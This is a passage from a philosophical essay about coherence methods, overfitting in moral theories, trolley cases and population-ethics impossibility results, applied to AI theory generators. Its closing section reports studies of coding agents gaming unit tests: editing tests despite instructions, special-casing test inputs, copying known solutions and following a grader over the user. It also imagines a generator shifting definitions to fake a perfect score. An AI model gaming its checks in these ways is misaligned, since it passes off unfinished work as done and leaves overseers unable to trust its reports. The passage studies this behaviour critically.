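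Defenders answer that wide reflection would usually dislodge such a view, and that no method can help an inquirer who refuses to give up an absurd starting point. Knight compares this person to a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, go further and deny that coherence is enough. On their version, background theories about intuition, memory and other sources determine which commitments have some credibility independent of the process. Independent credibility is the right kind of thing to require, but Beisbart and Brun think people must justify these background theories by reflective equilibrium as well. A generator that could write its own theory of which intuitions to trust would have one more way to remove intuitions that conflict with its moral theory.

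### Whether moral truth is tidy

Systematicity had the largest weight in the medical example, which makes sense if the moral truth consists of a few principles from which the rest follows. But Ross's theory has seven basic duties. In the model, a theory with seven principles and a content of twelve sentences gets 0.75 for systematicity, while any theory with one principle gets 1. If Ross was right, the true theory loses points for having seven principles rather than one.

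Matthieu Queloz raises a similar problem for language models in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). Truths about the physical world fit together, so a model can use some of them to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. If two dates in a biography conflict, for example, at least one is wrong. Queloz draws on philosophers who doubt that truths about values fit together in this way. Liberty and equality may both matter, yet conflict in ways that no principle can resolve. Queloz argues that the less systematic such truths are, the less a model can use coherence to find them, and the larger the role people have in practical decisions.

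Philosophers disagree about whether moral truth is systematic, and supporters of simple theories can point out that ethics has often advanced by finding a general principle behind scattered judgments. A developer who fixes the weight on systematicity takes a side before the program has processed any arguments. The developer could at least run the generator with several weights and see which conclusions hold under all of them. In the medical example, the belief that doctors must treat patients who want treatment appears in both of the best states, but the beliefs about refusals and seat belts do not.

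### If equilibrium makes a view correct

Constructivists who regard reflective equilibrium as the correct procedure can reply that there is no further moral truth that a view in equilibrium could fail to match. On this view, the score measures the target itself, and a machine that raises it is making moral progress. Rawls lent this position some support when he described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

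This reply would succeed if the score measured the equilibrium constructivists have in mind. Rawls's ideal requires a person to consider every plausible description of their moral outlook and all the relevant philosophical arguments, and he doubted that anyone could reach it. The formal model contains only a few sentences and generates no new arguments. Even for a constructivist, then, Z is a proxy for a much more demanding state, and a theory could score very well on Z yet fail at the first objection from outside the pool.

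It also matters whose equilibrium it is. Knight emphasizes that principles affect the outcome only if the person comes to accept them. When the program deletes Diagnosis from a list of commitments, no doctor or patient has changed their mind, and the program has at best predicted that someone would. To test the prediction, one would have to show a person the argument and see whether they gave up the judgment.

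Two conflicting views can also tie. If equilibrium makes a view correct, the states built on Choice and Life would both be correct for the same person, though one permits seat-belt laws and the other forbids them. T. M. Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views may be equally justified, and thinks this leads to pluralism rather than relativism. That may be right, but a person who asked a theory generator for advice would receive only one of the two, selected at random or by some preference of the system's unrelated to ethics. Scanlon also denies that careful reflection is always enough to justify the resulting principles, so the constructivist can't simply rely on the method's leading defenders for support.

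Daniels added a condition that bears on optimization. In a wide equilibrium, the background theories should support the principles on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments that the principles already fit. In Knight's example, a person feels strongly that no one should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. To support it, they add two claims: that no one should be badly off except through their own choices, and that no one is ever responsible for their choices. If they believe the claim about responsibility only because of the original feeling, the larger theory looks well supported but has no support beyond that feeling.

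Michael DePaul thought Daniels's condition unnecessary, because a person who deliberately invented background beliefs to fit their principles wouldn't be following the method. With a theory generator, no one has to do this deliberately. If developers reward wide coherence, selection pressure will favour whatever background theories fit the preferred principles, and the generator can supply dozens of them. The condition would then be useful, and reviewers could apply it by requiring evidence for each background theory from people who had no stake in the moral conclusion. This would be fairly easy for a claim about how poverty affects health, but harder for one about free will, where much of the evidence consists of more intuitions.

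Goodhart effects can occur without a fixed true value. Even if a restaurant's quality is nothing more than how much people enjoy eating there, when the owner buys five-star reviews, the rating stops predicting whether the next customer will enjoy the meal. Similarly, a high equilibrium score may predict that a thoughtful person will still accept a theory after a year of reading objections to it. If the prediction gets worse as a generator pushes the score up, that is a Goodhart effect, and constructivists have as much reason as realists to worry about it. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to define whatever maximizes Z as correct. Proxy and target would then coincide trivially, but random killing would also be right for the person who began by believing in it.

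### Applying the method to language models

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Matthew Brophy (2025) recommends the wide version of the method and compares it to constitutional AI, a training technique in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. The two have a similar structure, but constitutional AI mostly corrects the answers to fit the principles, rather than the reverse. Brophy wants developers to revise the principles too when these conflict with considered judgments or background theories, and thinks an open revision process would make the principles more legitimate.

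That would fix a weakness, since an error in a badly written principle otherwise affects every answer. If people revise the principles by comparing them with their own judgments, those judgments remain a check on the model. But if the model revises both the principles and the judgments, and training rewards the fit between them, it is in the same position as the program that gave up Refusal and Diagnosis to gain two hundredths of a point.

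Some philosophers already take judgments about cases from the public and leave the theorizing to the philosopher, partly because philosophers' own judgments tend to drift towards their theories. The drawback, Knight notes, is that the judgments and principles no longer adjust to each other in one person's mind. That may be worth accepting when an AI generates the theories, because the public could still change its mind on hearing a good argument, and the AI would have to persuade people instead of editing the judgments itself.

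## Trolley cases and theories fitted to intuitions

Reflective equilibrium allows moral philosophers to revise their judgments about cases as well as their principles. In practice, they often hold the judgments fixed and rewrite the principle until it fits. The best-known example is the trolley problem, which began with a 1967 article by Philippa Foot.

In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case *Trolley*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may do this. In *Bridge*, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that is wrong. Both choices kill one person to save five, so a theory based only on saving the greater number needs another clause to permit the first and forbid the second.

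### A clause for every case

One candidate is the old doctrine of double effect. It forbids intending a death, even as a means to a greater good, but sometimes permits an act that causes a death one merely foresees. The person on the bridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the bystander's plan would still work if the side track were empty. Foot replied with a case in which a doctor can save five patients only by using a gas that will also kill someone who cannot leave the room. The doctor doesn't intend that death, but using the gas still seems wrong.

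Kamm (2013), in the lecture *How Was the Trolley Turned?*, proposed a finer principle. Roughly, we may save people in a way that kills someone else if the death results from their being safe or from the removal of the threat to them, but not if it results from a mere means to making them safe. Turning the trolley away is itself the removal of the threat to the five, whereas the gas is a means that later produces a cure.

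The principle can even allow turning the trolley in Thomson's *Loop*, in which the side track curves back towards the five and the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. This is because the only danger left after the turn is one that the turn created. In Kamm's *Tractor Case*, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit one person, whose body will stop the tractor. The principle forbids turning the trolley in this case, because the five are still in danger from the tractor when the trolley turns away.

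In *Tractor Case II*, the turning trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor, and the victim's body does nothing useful. The case is otherwise the same. Kamm thinks turning the trolley is now permissible, but the principle still forbids it, for the same reason as before. She attributes the problem to "generalizing from too narrow a set of cases" and suggests a further distinction. The table restates the clauses in everyday words.

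| Case | Verdict | Clause that the case invites |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Permissible | Save the greater number |
| Bridge | Wrong | Don't use someone's death as a means |
| Gas | Wrong | Don't use a mere means that directly kills someone |
| Loop | Permissible | A death may be useful if it only blocks a danger that the rescue created |
| Tractor Case | Probably wrong | It may not be useful for removing a danger that was there anyway |
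| Tractor Case II | Permissible | A second danger doesn't matter if something harmless removes it |

GenEth's principle grew in much the same way, reaching five clauses after six driving cases. Kamm warns her audience that, however many cases she discusses, "they will not be enough!" She also holds that a principle should reflect something morally important as well as fit the cases. She suggests that permissible killings substitute one victim for others, while impermissible ones subordinate one person to others. Her requirement gives some protection against arbitrary clauses, though a clever author can often find a rationale after the fact.

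### Kant on marriage

Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that this way of working carries a risk that scientists know well and ethicists mostly ignore. He suggests treating many moral theories as models, which use the plain facts of a case to predict whether an act is right or wrong. Moral laws, if there are any, are what make it right or wrong. Biologists learned a great deal about cell membranes from a model that isn't a law of nature, and ethicists could likewise learn from models that simplify or are partly false.

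Powers takes an example of an overfitted model from Immanuel Kant. One of Kant's basic principles tells us to treat humanity, in any person, always as an end and never merely as a means. It makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant accepted the husband's superiority in marriage, as people around him did. To get that verdict from the principle, one has to attach a special clause about husbands and wives. (Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.)

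Powers finds four faults in such a model. First, the clause is ad hoc. Second, a modeller who accepts such clauses can fit any verdicts, so we learn nothing from the fit. Third, the model predicts badly, because a clause that ranks husbands above wives implies that unequal incomes and unequal roles in public life are also fine. Fourth, the model can no longer be used to detect a bad verdict. Without the clause, Kant's principle conflicts with the marriage customs of his time, and the conflict is a sign that one of the two is mistaken.

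The example is a little too easy because modern readers already know which verdict was bad. It also involves only one extra clause, and counting clauses would not distinguish that clause from an exception for killing in self-defence. Powers treats overfitting as a sign that something is wrong with a model, which is a more modest claim than saying that every exception is a mistake.

### The curve through every point

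In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), the philosopher Timothy Williamson uses a graph to explain the problem. Suppose a scientist measures something at 20 different temperatures. Some equation with 20 adjustable numbers will always produce a curve that passes exactly through all 20 points, even if several of the measurements are wrong. New measurements will almost certainly miss the curve. The scientist can then find a longer equation that also fits the new points, but its curve may swing even more wildly between points.

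Scientists therefore prefer equations with few adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, and accept that the curve will miss some points. A bad measurement then stands out, and they can check whether the instrument malfunctioned.

Philosophers who abandon a theory at the first counterexample take a related risk. Williamson calls this method *error-fragile*, a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single mistaken verdict can permanently eliminate a true theory. If philosophers instead add a clause to fit the mistaken verdict, they build the mistake into the theory.

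A large set of verdicts almost certainly contains some mistakes. If each of 20 verdicts has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. Asking more people may not help much. Williamson notes that philosophers' verdicts on thought experiments mostly match those of lay people, but if a mistake comes from a mental shortcut all humans share, everyone will repeat it.

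### Twenty cases and two mistakes

Suppose theorists test moral theories against people's intuitions about 20 yes-or-no cases of harming one person to save several, and two of those intuitions are mistaken. One theorist adds an exception for every case that doesn't fit, so the theory matches all 20 intuitions and is wrong about two cases. Another theorist allows only two clauses, and the best theory of that kind matches 18 intuitions. It is right about all 20 cases if the two intuitions it misses are the mistaken ones, but wrong about four if both are correct.

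| Theory | Intuitions matched | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| An exception for every misfit | 20 | 18 |
| Two clauses, missing both mistaken intuitions | 18 | 20 |
| Two clauses, missing one mistaken and one sound intuition | 18 | 18 |
| Two clauses, missing two sound intuitions | 18 | 16 |

We can hope for the second row because a simple theory rarely fits well by luck. Suppose a clause could mention any of ten features, which allows 45 theories of the form "permissible unless the act has feature A or feature B". If the 20 verdicts had been decided by coin tosses, the chance that any of these theories would match at least 18 of them would be below 1%.

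So when one of the 45 does match 18 intuitions, the match probably reflects a real pattern in them, and the two that don't fit are worth re-examining. The pattern could still be a shared bias. But the theory with unlimited exceptions would have matched all 20 coin tosses, so its perfect score is no evidence of a pattern.

### Cheap exceptions and invented features

A philosopher who adds an exception to a moral theory usually has to defend it in print, and readers object when a theory has too many. An AI system that generates moral theories could write a thousand exceptions in minutes, each with a fluent justification that appeals to respect for persons. If training rewards only agreement with intuitions, it will favour theories that include such exceptions.

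The number of clauses in a theory is also a proxy, so subtracting points for each clause is an imperfect safeguard. Williamson warns that counting adjustable numbers is only a rough guide to flexibility. A wave has three adjustable numbers, one fewer than a cubic curve, yet it can pass through all sorts of data if its crests are close enough together.

In ethics, the flexibility can come from the vocabulary, where counting clauses doesn't detect it. A generator that could invent 1,000 features, instead of choosing from ten, would have 499,500 two-clause theories to search. On average, about 100 of them would match at least 18 of 20 coin tosses, and each would look as simple as the theory in the second row. Whoever runs the test would therefore have to fix the vocabulary in advance, or penalize new terms as well as new clauses. Even then, the definition of a word like "improperly" can include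 any number of exceptions.

In the blog post *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco discusses the objection that flexibility may be harmless, since modern AI models have astronomical numbers of parameters and don't seem to overfit. Greco reports Williamson's answer that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and that a black box with trillions of parameters doesn't provide it.

That answer is less persuasive to people who only want an adviser that gives the right verdicts. But they would struggle to confirm that its verdicts are right, because ethics lacks the feedback developers get when they test a language model on text it hasn't seen.

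### Choosing which cases count

As a safeguard, Powers proposes that theorists should give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. The idea comes from Gettier cases, puzzles about knowledge in which someone has a well-supported belief that is true only by luck, as when a person reads the right time from a stopped clock. Powers's students can invent new Gettier cases in five minutes, which suggests that a simple rule generates them.

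The description "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both Trolley and Bridge. Powers doubts that it also generates the Tractor Cases, which seem to require an additional element. If a model gives a strange verdict about a Tractor Case, perhaps the mistake was applying the model to that case.

The boundary is unclear. Both Tractor Cases offer a choice between harming one person and letting five die, so the recipe as worded seems to cover them. Powers gives no test for when a recipe is too complex, and grants that anyone looking for exceptionless moral laws must account for the Tractor Cases. The remedy is therefore better suited to people who want a useful model than to people who want the true theory.

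Who writes the recipe also matters. A developer who favors utilitarianism could decide that footbridges are too exotic to include, and so drop the case that counts against the theory. Reviewers could prevent this by settling the recipe before the generator produces any cases.

### Different theories with the same verdicts

Even if all 20 intuitions were sound and a simple theory matched every one, the theory could still be wrong about *why* acts are right or wrong, because rival theories can give the same verdict in every case for different reasons.

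Consequentialists think an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Critics object that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it has the best outcome. In 1993 James Dreier described a simple way to accommodate such objections, now called *consequentializing*. The consequentialist takes whatever features the rival theory treats as relevant and counts them as part of the outcome, so that a broken promise is bad in itself. S. A. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which a consequentialist can reproduce by assigning infinite disvalue to one's own lies. Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible rival theory.

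The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could break one of his promises to prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking one of theirs. According to common sense, Abe should keep his promise, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentialists can accommodate this judgment by letting the ranking of outcomes vary with the agent. In Abe's ranking, one broken promise of his own is worse than two by other people, and Bert's promises have the same priority in Bert's ranking.

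A Kantian can also reproduce all of utilitarianism's verdicts by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness. Benjamin Sachs suggested a cruder method, a list with one DO or DON'T for every verdict. Such a list is the extreme form of a theory with an exception for every case, and Baumann remarks in *Going Algorithmic* that it is barely recognizable as a moral theory.

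Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of outcomes that everyone should maximize, and shows that some moral theories can't be consequentialized in this sense. One such theory permits any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options would produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is permissible and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both permissible. No single ranking gives both results, because the first requires the option worth 100 to rank above the option worth 80, and the second requires them to rank equally.

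Brown's definition also rules out rankings that vary from one agent to another, which most consequentializers rely on, so the disagreement is partly about what to call consequentialism. Many rival theories can still give the same verdicts.

Dreier thinks the members of such a pair are one theory in two notations, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But a theory's reasons can make a practical difference. Two groups might both live by the Ten Commandments, one because God wills it and the other because it ranks outcomes in which it keeps them above all others. If both groups became convinced that God wills something else, only the first would have to change its verdicts.

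A test that compares verdicts on a fixed list of cases cannot distinguish between theories that give the same verdicts on those cases. A developer could present one set of verdicts to Kantians as respect for persons and to utilitarians as the pursuit of good outcomes, and the score would be the same each time. Restating a theory in terms of outcomes can also make it appear simpler than it is on a crude measure of simplicity. "Do whatever has the best outcome" is a single clause, but the ranking of outcomes it relies on can contain any number of exceptions.

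### How much simplicity should count

Williamson says that scientists accept a looser fit in exchange for fewer degrees of freedom. Powers treats simplicity only as a tiebreaker between moral models that are equal in every other relevant respect, since a complex model may explain more or cover more cases. This difference determines which theory is chosen in the example with 20 cases. Scores of 18 and 20 are not a tie, so Powers's tiebreaker would never favour the two-clause theory.

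How much a theory's disagreement with intuitions should count against it depends on how reliable those intuitions are. If each of 20 verdicts has a 90% chance of being right, we should expect two to be wrong, and a theory that disagrees with two may well be correct. If each has a 99% chance, all 20 will be right 82% of the time, and a theory that disagrees with two is probably mistaken.

Moral reality may also be complicated, and Williamson grants that some additions to a theory bring great progress. Around 1960, for example, the philosopher Saul Kripke revolutionized the formal study of possibility and necessity by adding a parameter for "possible worlds". A new clause is more promising if it also handles cases other than the one that prompted it. Unlike a clause that mentions only tractors, Kamm's distinction between removing a threat and using a mere means does this to some extent, since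 it covers both the gas and a bomb that would stop the trolley but kill a bystander.

Moral particularists go further and hold, as Greco describes them, that there are no defensible moral principles. They would therefore expect every principle to eventually face a counterexample like the Tractor Case. The drawback is that they can't explain a verdict by citing a principle. If they are right, no theory generator can succeed, and people should ask AI systems for good judgment about particular cases instead.

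### When to dismiss an intuition

A preference for simple theories can become an excuse for ignoring awkward intuitions. Greco (2025), in a review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", meaning someone who will accept a strange conclusion to keep a simple theory. Williamson believes, for example, that a single hair marks the boundary between bald and not bald.

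Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, sets strict conditions for dismissing an intuition. He compares bad counterexamples to fool's gold because first impressions aren't enough to identify them. Gettier cases are the standard objection to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and a defender of the theory might blame our verdicts about them on a faulty mental shortcut. Williamson would require the defender to name the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict. The defender would also have to explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief when people use it differently. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to meet these conditions.

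In 2008, Thomson changed her mind about her own case and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley, partly because people should not impose a sacrifice on someone else that they would refuse to make themselves. If she was right, philosophers had spent more than twenty years fitting principles to a mistaken verdict. She suggested that people approve of turning the trolley because they judge by how drastic an assault on the victim is, and merely turning a trolley doesn't seem drastic.

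Kamm tested that diagnosis with another case. The bystander can save the five by turning a second trolley into the first, but the second trolley will run someone over on its way. The bystander is again merely turning a trolley, yet Kamm doubts that people would find it permissible. A survey could check her guess. Evaluators could likewise require a theory generator to give a diagnosis that others can test before it discards a verdict.

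A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) argues that if people consistently use words in ways that depart from a simple analysis, the theory itself should explain the pattern instead of blaming it on a shortcut. The commenter is less sure about metaphysics, where it is harder to collect intuitions from people with no stake in the theory. Moral intuitions differ in whether the people reporting them have such a stake. A verdict on Bridge from thousands of people who have never read moral philosophy is harder to set aside than a verdict on Tractor Case II from the philosopher who designed it.

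## Conditions that cannot all be met: population ethics and coding tests

A theory with enough clauses can match any list of verdicts about trolley problems, but philosophers have proved that no theory, however many clauses it has, can meet certain sets of conditions in population ethics. Philosophers in this field compare possible populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go. They state their intuitions as general conditions, such as that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second.

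### A proof with three populations

Derek Parfit described the best-known problem in 1984 and named it the *repugnant conclusion*. For any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most philosophers who write about this conclusion have tried to avoid it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts it and derives it from three conditions:

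- *Benign addition*: it is better if everyone who already exists becomes better off and some extra people with lives worth living exist too.
- *Non-anti-egalitarianism*: if the same people have more welfare in total, more on average and a more equal distribution, that is better.
- *Transitivity*: if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

A small version of the proof needs three populations. The numbers measure how good each life is for the person living it, and zero means the life is neither good nor bad.

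| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101 and 990 people at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ differs from A in that each of the ten people has one more unit and there are 990 additional people whose lives are just worth living, so benign addition ranks A+ above A. Z has the same 1,000 people as A+, with their welfare shared equally and then one unit added for each person, so non-anti-egalitarianism ranks Z above A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A. With enough extra people, the same steps work from any starting population, and everyone's welfare in the final population can be as close to zero as one likes.

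So no theory can meet all three conditions and also avoid the repugnant conclusion. Ranking populations by total welfare meets the conditions but puts Z first. Ranking them by average welfare puts A first, but it breaks benign addition and has the nasty consequence that adding one person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Adding one person at −1 to population A lowers the average to 90.8, while adding 990 people at 1 lowers it to 1.99.

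### Arrhenius's stronger theorem

Someone who doesn't mind the repugnant conclusion can keep Huemer's three conditions and stop there. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, closed off that exit with a theorem that doesn't require a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion. It uses five conditions, which in rough form are:

- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
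- *General non-extreme priority*: giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for one person being slightly worse off.
- *Non-elitism*: one person's slight loss can also be made up for by lifting enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some amount of suffering such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding that suffering.
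- *Weak quality addition*: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living.

Ranking populations by total welfare violates the last of these conditions. Ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000. Ten people in torment at −100, together with 2,001 people at 1, have a total of 1,001, so the total view ranks the second population higher. Arrhenius calls this the *very repugnant conclusion*, and many people who can accept Z are reluctant to accept it. A theory can't avoid the theorem by leaving some populations unranked, since the theorem covers such theories too.

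If the theorem's background assumptions hold, at least one of the five conditions is false. Their probabilities of being true can then average at most 80%, however obvious each one looks alone. Arrhenius has raised the worry that this undermines moral intuition in general. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, disagrees and compares the conditions to lottery tickets. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, we can be extremely confident that any given ticket will lose, although we know that one will win, and nobody concludes that we are bad at judging lotteries. The average doubt about each condition must be much larger than the doubt about each ticket, because there are only five conditions. Still, people can sometimes give up the weakest of several inconsistent claims without doubting the rest.

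On the same assumptions, the true theory of population ethics, if there is one, would fail at least one of the five tests. A developer who rewarded a theory generator for producing theories that pass all five would therefore be rewarding something other than truth.

### Three ways to seem to pass

A theory can appear to meet every condition only if someone weakens a condition, changes what its words mean, or denies an assumption that the list leaves out, and philosophers have tried all three.

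On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level, say 10, and a life below that level makes the world worse. To score a population, we subtract 10 from each person's welfare and add up the results. A scores 900, Z −7,000 and A+ −8,000, so A comes first, and the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion by rejecting benign addition. It also violates weak non-sadism. Ten people in torment at −100 score −1,100, whereas 123 people with lives just worth living, at 1, score −1,107, so they count as worse. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought it unfair to call this conclusion sadistic, because people who hold the view would regret the suffering, but he could not see how the view could be true.

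A change of definition can hide the failure. Suppose the theory defines a life "worth living" as one above 10. The lives of the 990 extra people in A+ then don't count as worth living, so benign addition doesn't apply to them and the theory satisfies it. But under this definition a life at 11 is barely worth living, and 901 such lives score higher than A. The theory therefore implies the repugnant conclusion again, though in a milder form because a life at 11 is fairly good. The theory can seem to pass both tests only if "worth living" means "above 10" in one and "above zero" in the other. A reviewer could catch this by requiring one definition throughout.

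*Lexical thresholds.* Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* discusses a theory that meets all five of Arrhenius's conditions as stated in words. The theory starts from Roger Crisp's thought experiment, in which a soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life, of any length, of an oyster with mild pleasures. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

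The theory therefore gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. It adds up each kind separately and compares populations by higher goods, using lower goods only to break ties. If the ten original people in A+ are the only people in either population with higher goods, A+ has the greater total, so non-anti-egalitarianism no longer ranks Z above it.

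Arrhenius's proof assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one, but this assumption is not among the five conditions. It is false under the lexical theory, because no series of slight losses of pleasure adds up to the loss of a higher good. Someone who checked only the five conditions would have found nothing wrong.

Thornley restores the impossibility by adding risk. His amended conditions require only that enough benefits to other people can justify a tiny extra risk to one person, which can be as low as one in 10<sup>100</sup>. A coin with that chance of heads, tossed a billion times a second since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads. But if each tiny increase in risk is justified, transitivity implies that enough of them together are justified, even when they make the loss certain. To avoid this conclusion, someone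 who ranks higher goods first has to hold that no amount of pleasure for others could justify even a one-in-10<sup>100</sup> extra risk to one person's autonomy.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is always transitive. This would let us say that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z, which is what many people think when they consider the pairs one at a time. The theory would get full marks on a test with a separate question for each pair. Arrhenius's five conditions don't include transitivity either, because he builds it into his definition of a ranking.

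If "better than" is intransitive, a person who owns A and always trades for the better option will pay a little to swap it for A+, a little more to swap that for Z, and a little more again to get back to A. Critics reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer finds no reason to think so that doesn't already assume intransitivity. Thornley regards denying transitivity as at best a radical upheaval of our thinking about value and choice.

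### When an escape is a discovery

The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists other ways to avoid the conclusion, such as discounting the welfare of future people, and adds that the theories that avoid it have other counterintuitive results. Huemer argues that none of the theories he reviews has a compelling motivation apart from avoiding this conclusion and related ones. If he is right, they resemble a moral principle with an exception added only to give the accepted answer in a particular case.

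That seems too harsh for at least two of them. People can reach the view about Haydn and the oyster by thinking about single lives, without having heard of population ethics. And *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) says that one can argue for critical levels without mentioning the repugnant conclusion. For example, someone might think that a decision shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect, and also doubt that adding barely good lives is an improvement in realistic cases.

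Support of this kind is a good reason to treat a move as a discovery, and so is being open about its unwelcome implications. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who defend critical levels, openly accept that enough barely good lives can be worse than a world of torment. Other philosophers can then decide whether to follow them. By contrast, a generator would be gaming the tests if it reported a perfect score while the meaning of "worth living" shifted from one test to another.

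A generator could invent a motivation for an escape as easily as it could invent background theories, so reviewers should ask whether people found the motivation plausible before they knew which theory it would rescue.

Sometimes the right response to conflicting tests is to drop one. Zuber and colleagues, 29 researchers who include many leading figures in the field, argue that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why the test should be dropped. Some distrust the intuition behind it, partly because people can't grasp very large numbers. Huemer illustrates a related weakness with a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, which would be about 18 million miles thick after fifty folds. Others in the group doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning, or point out that the enormous populations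 in the repugnant conclusion may never be a real option.

Some readers objected to the paper's many-author format. In the forum discussion *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), one complained of "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority", and another asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people didn't disagree. Dean Spears, a co-author, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that statements with many authors are normal in neighbouring fields.

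The critics have a point about the number of signatures, but Zuber and colleagues named the test they wanted to drop, gave their reasons and applied the change to every theory. They weren't all neutral, since some had defended the repugnant conclusion for years. A developer who quietly removed the same test after a favourite theory had failed it would deserve much less trust. Removing the test doesn't make the other conditions compatible, because Arrhenius's theorem never used it.

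### Coding agents and impossible tasks

Programmers have a similar problem with *coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Programmers usually check this software with unit tests, short programs that compare its output with the expected answer. An agent can pass the tests by writing good code, or it can pass them without doing the job, which AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

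It is often hard to tell from a score whether an agent solved a task honestly or took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible, so any pass reveals a shortcut. It uses 103 short programming problems and 349 repair jobs from real software projects, with the tests changed to contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The instructions tell agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed.

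OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair jobs with one wrong answer. It passed 54% of those with two contradictory answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The agents cheated much less on the short problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong answer. Some agents changed the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that handled the test cases differently from other inputs.

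Small changes in the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Model | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (short problems) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (short problems) | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human (repair jobs) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human (repair jobs) | o3 | 49% | 12% |

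The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests cut the rate to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the normal versions of the tasks. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average rate from 33% to 38%.

Results from newer models are inconclusive. *ALEval* tested six 2026 models on the 103 short problems and found pass rates of 92.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.6% for GPT-5.4, 4.9% for Grok 4.20 and 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and GPT-5.4 always admitted what they had done, so the experimenters suspect that these models misunderstood the task. Changing the instructions alone cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, so these figures don't show that newer OpenAI models are worse than GPT-5.

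*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects results from ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in an early version of one benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. Cursor, which makes coding tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

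The evidence on whether more capable models do this more often is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming on much larger jobs, from small text-processing programs to whole operating-system kernels, by comparing results on visible and hidden tests. Rogero reports that more capable models gamed the tests less on *SpecBench*.

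Training can strengthen the habit. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on what the model o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grading program rewards. As training progressed, o3 increasingly did what the grader rewarded instead of what the person asked. This result is worrying for a theory generator because training on acceptance tests would apply similar pressure.

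### Contradictory tests for moral theories

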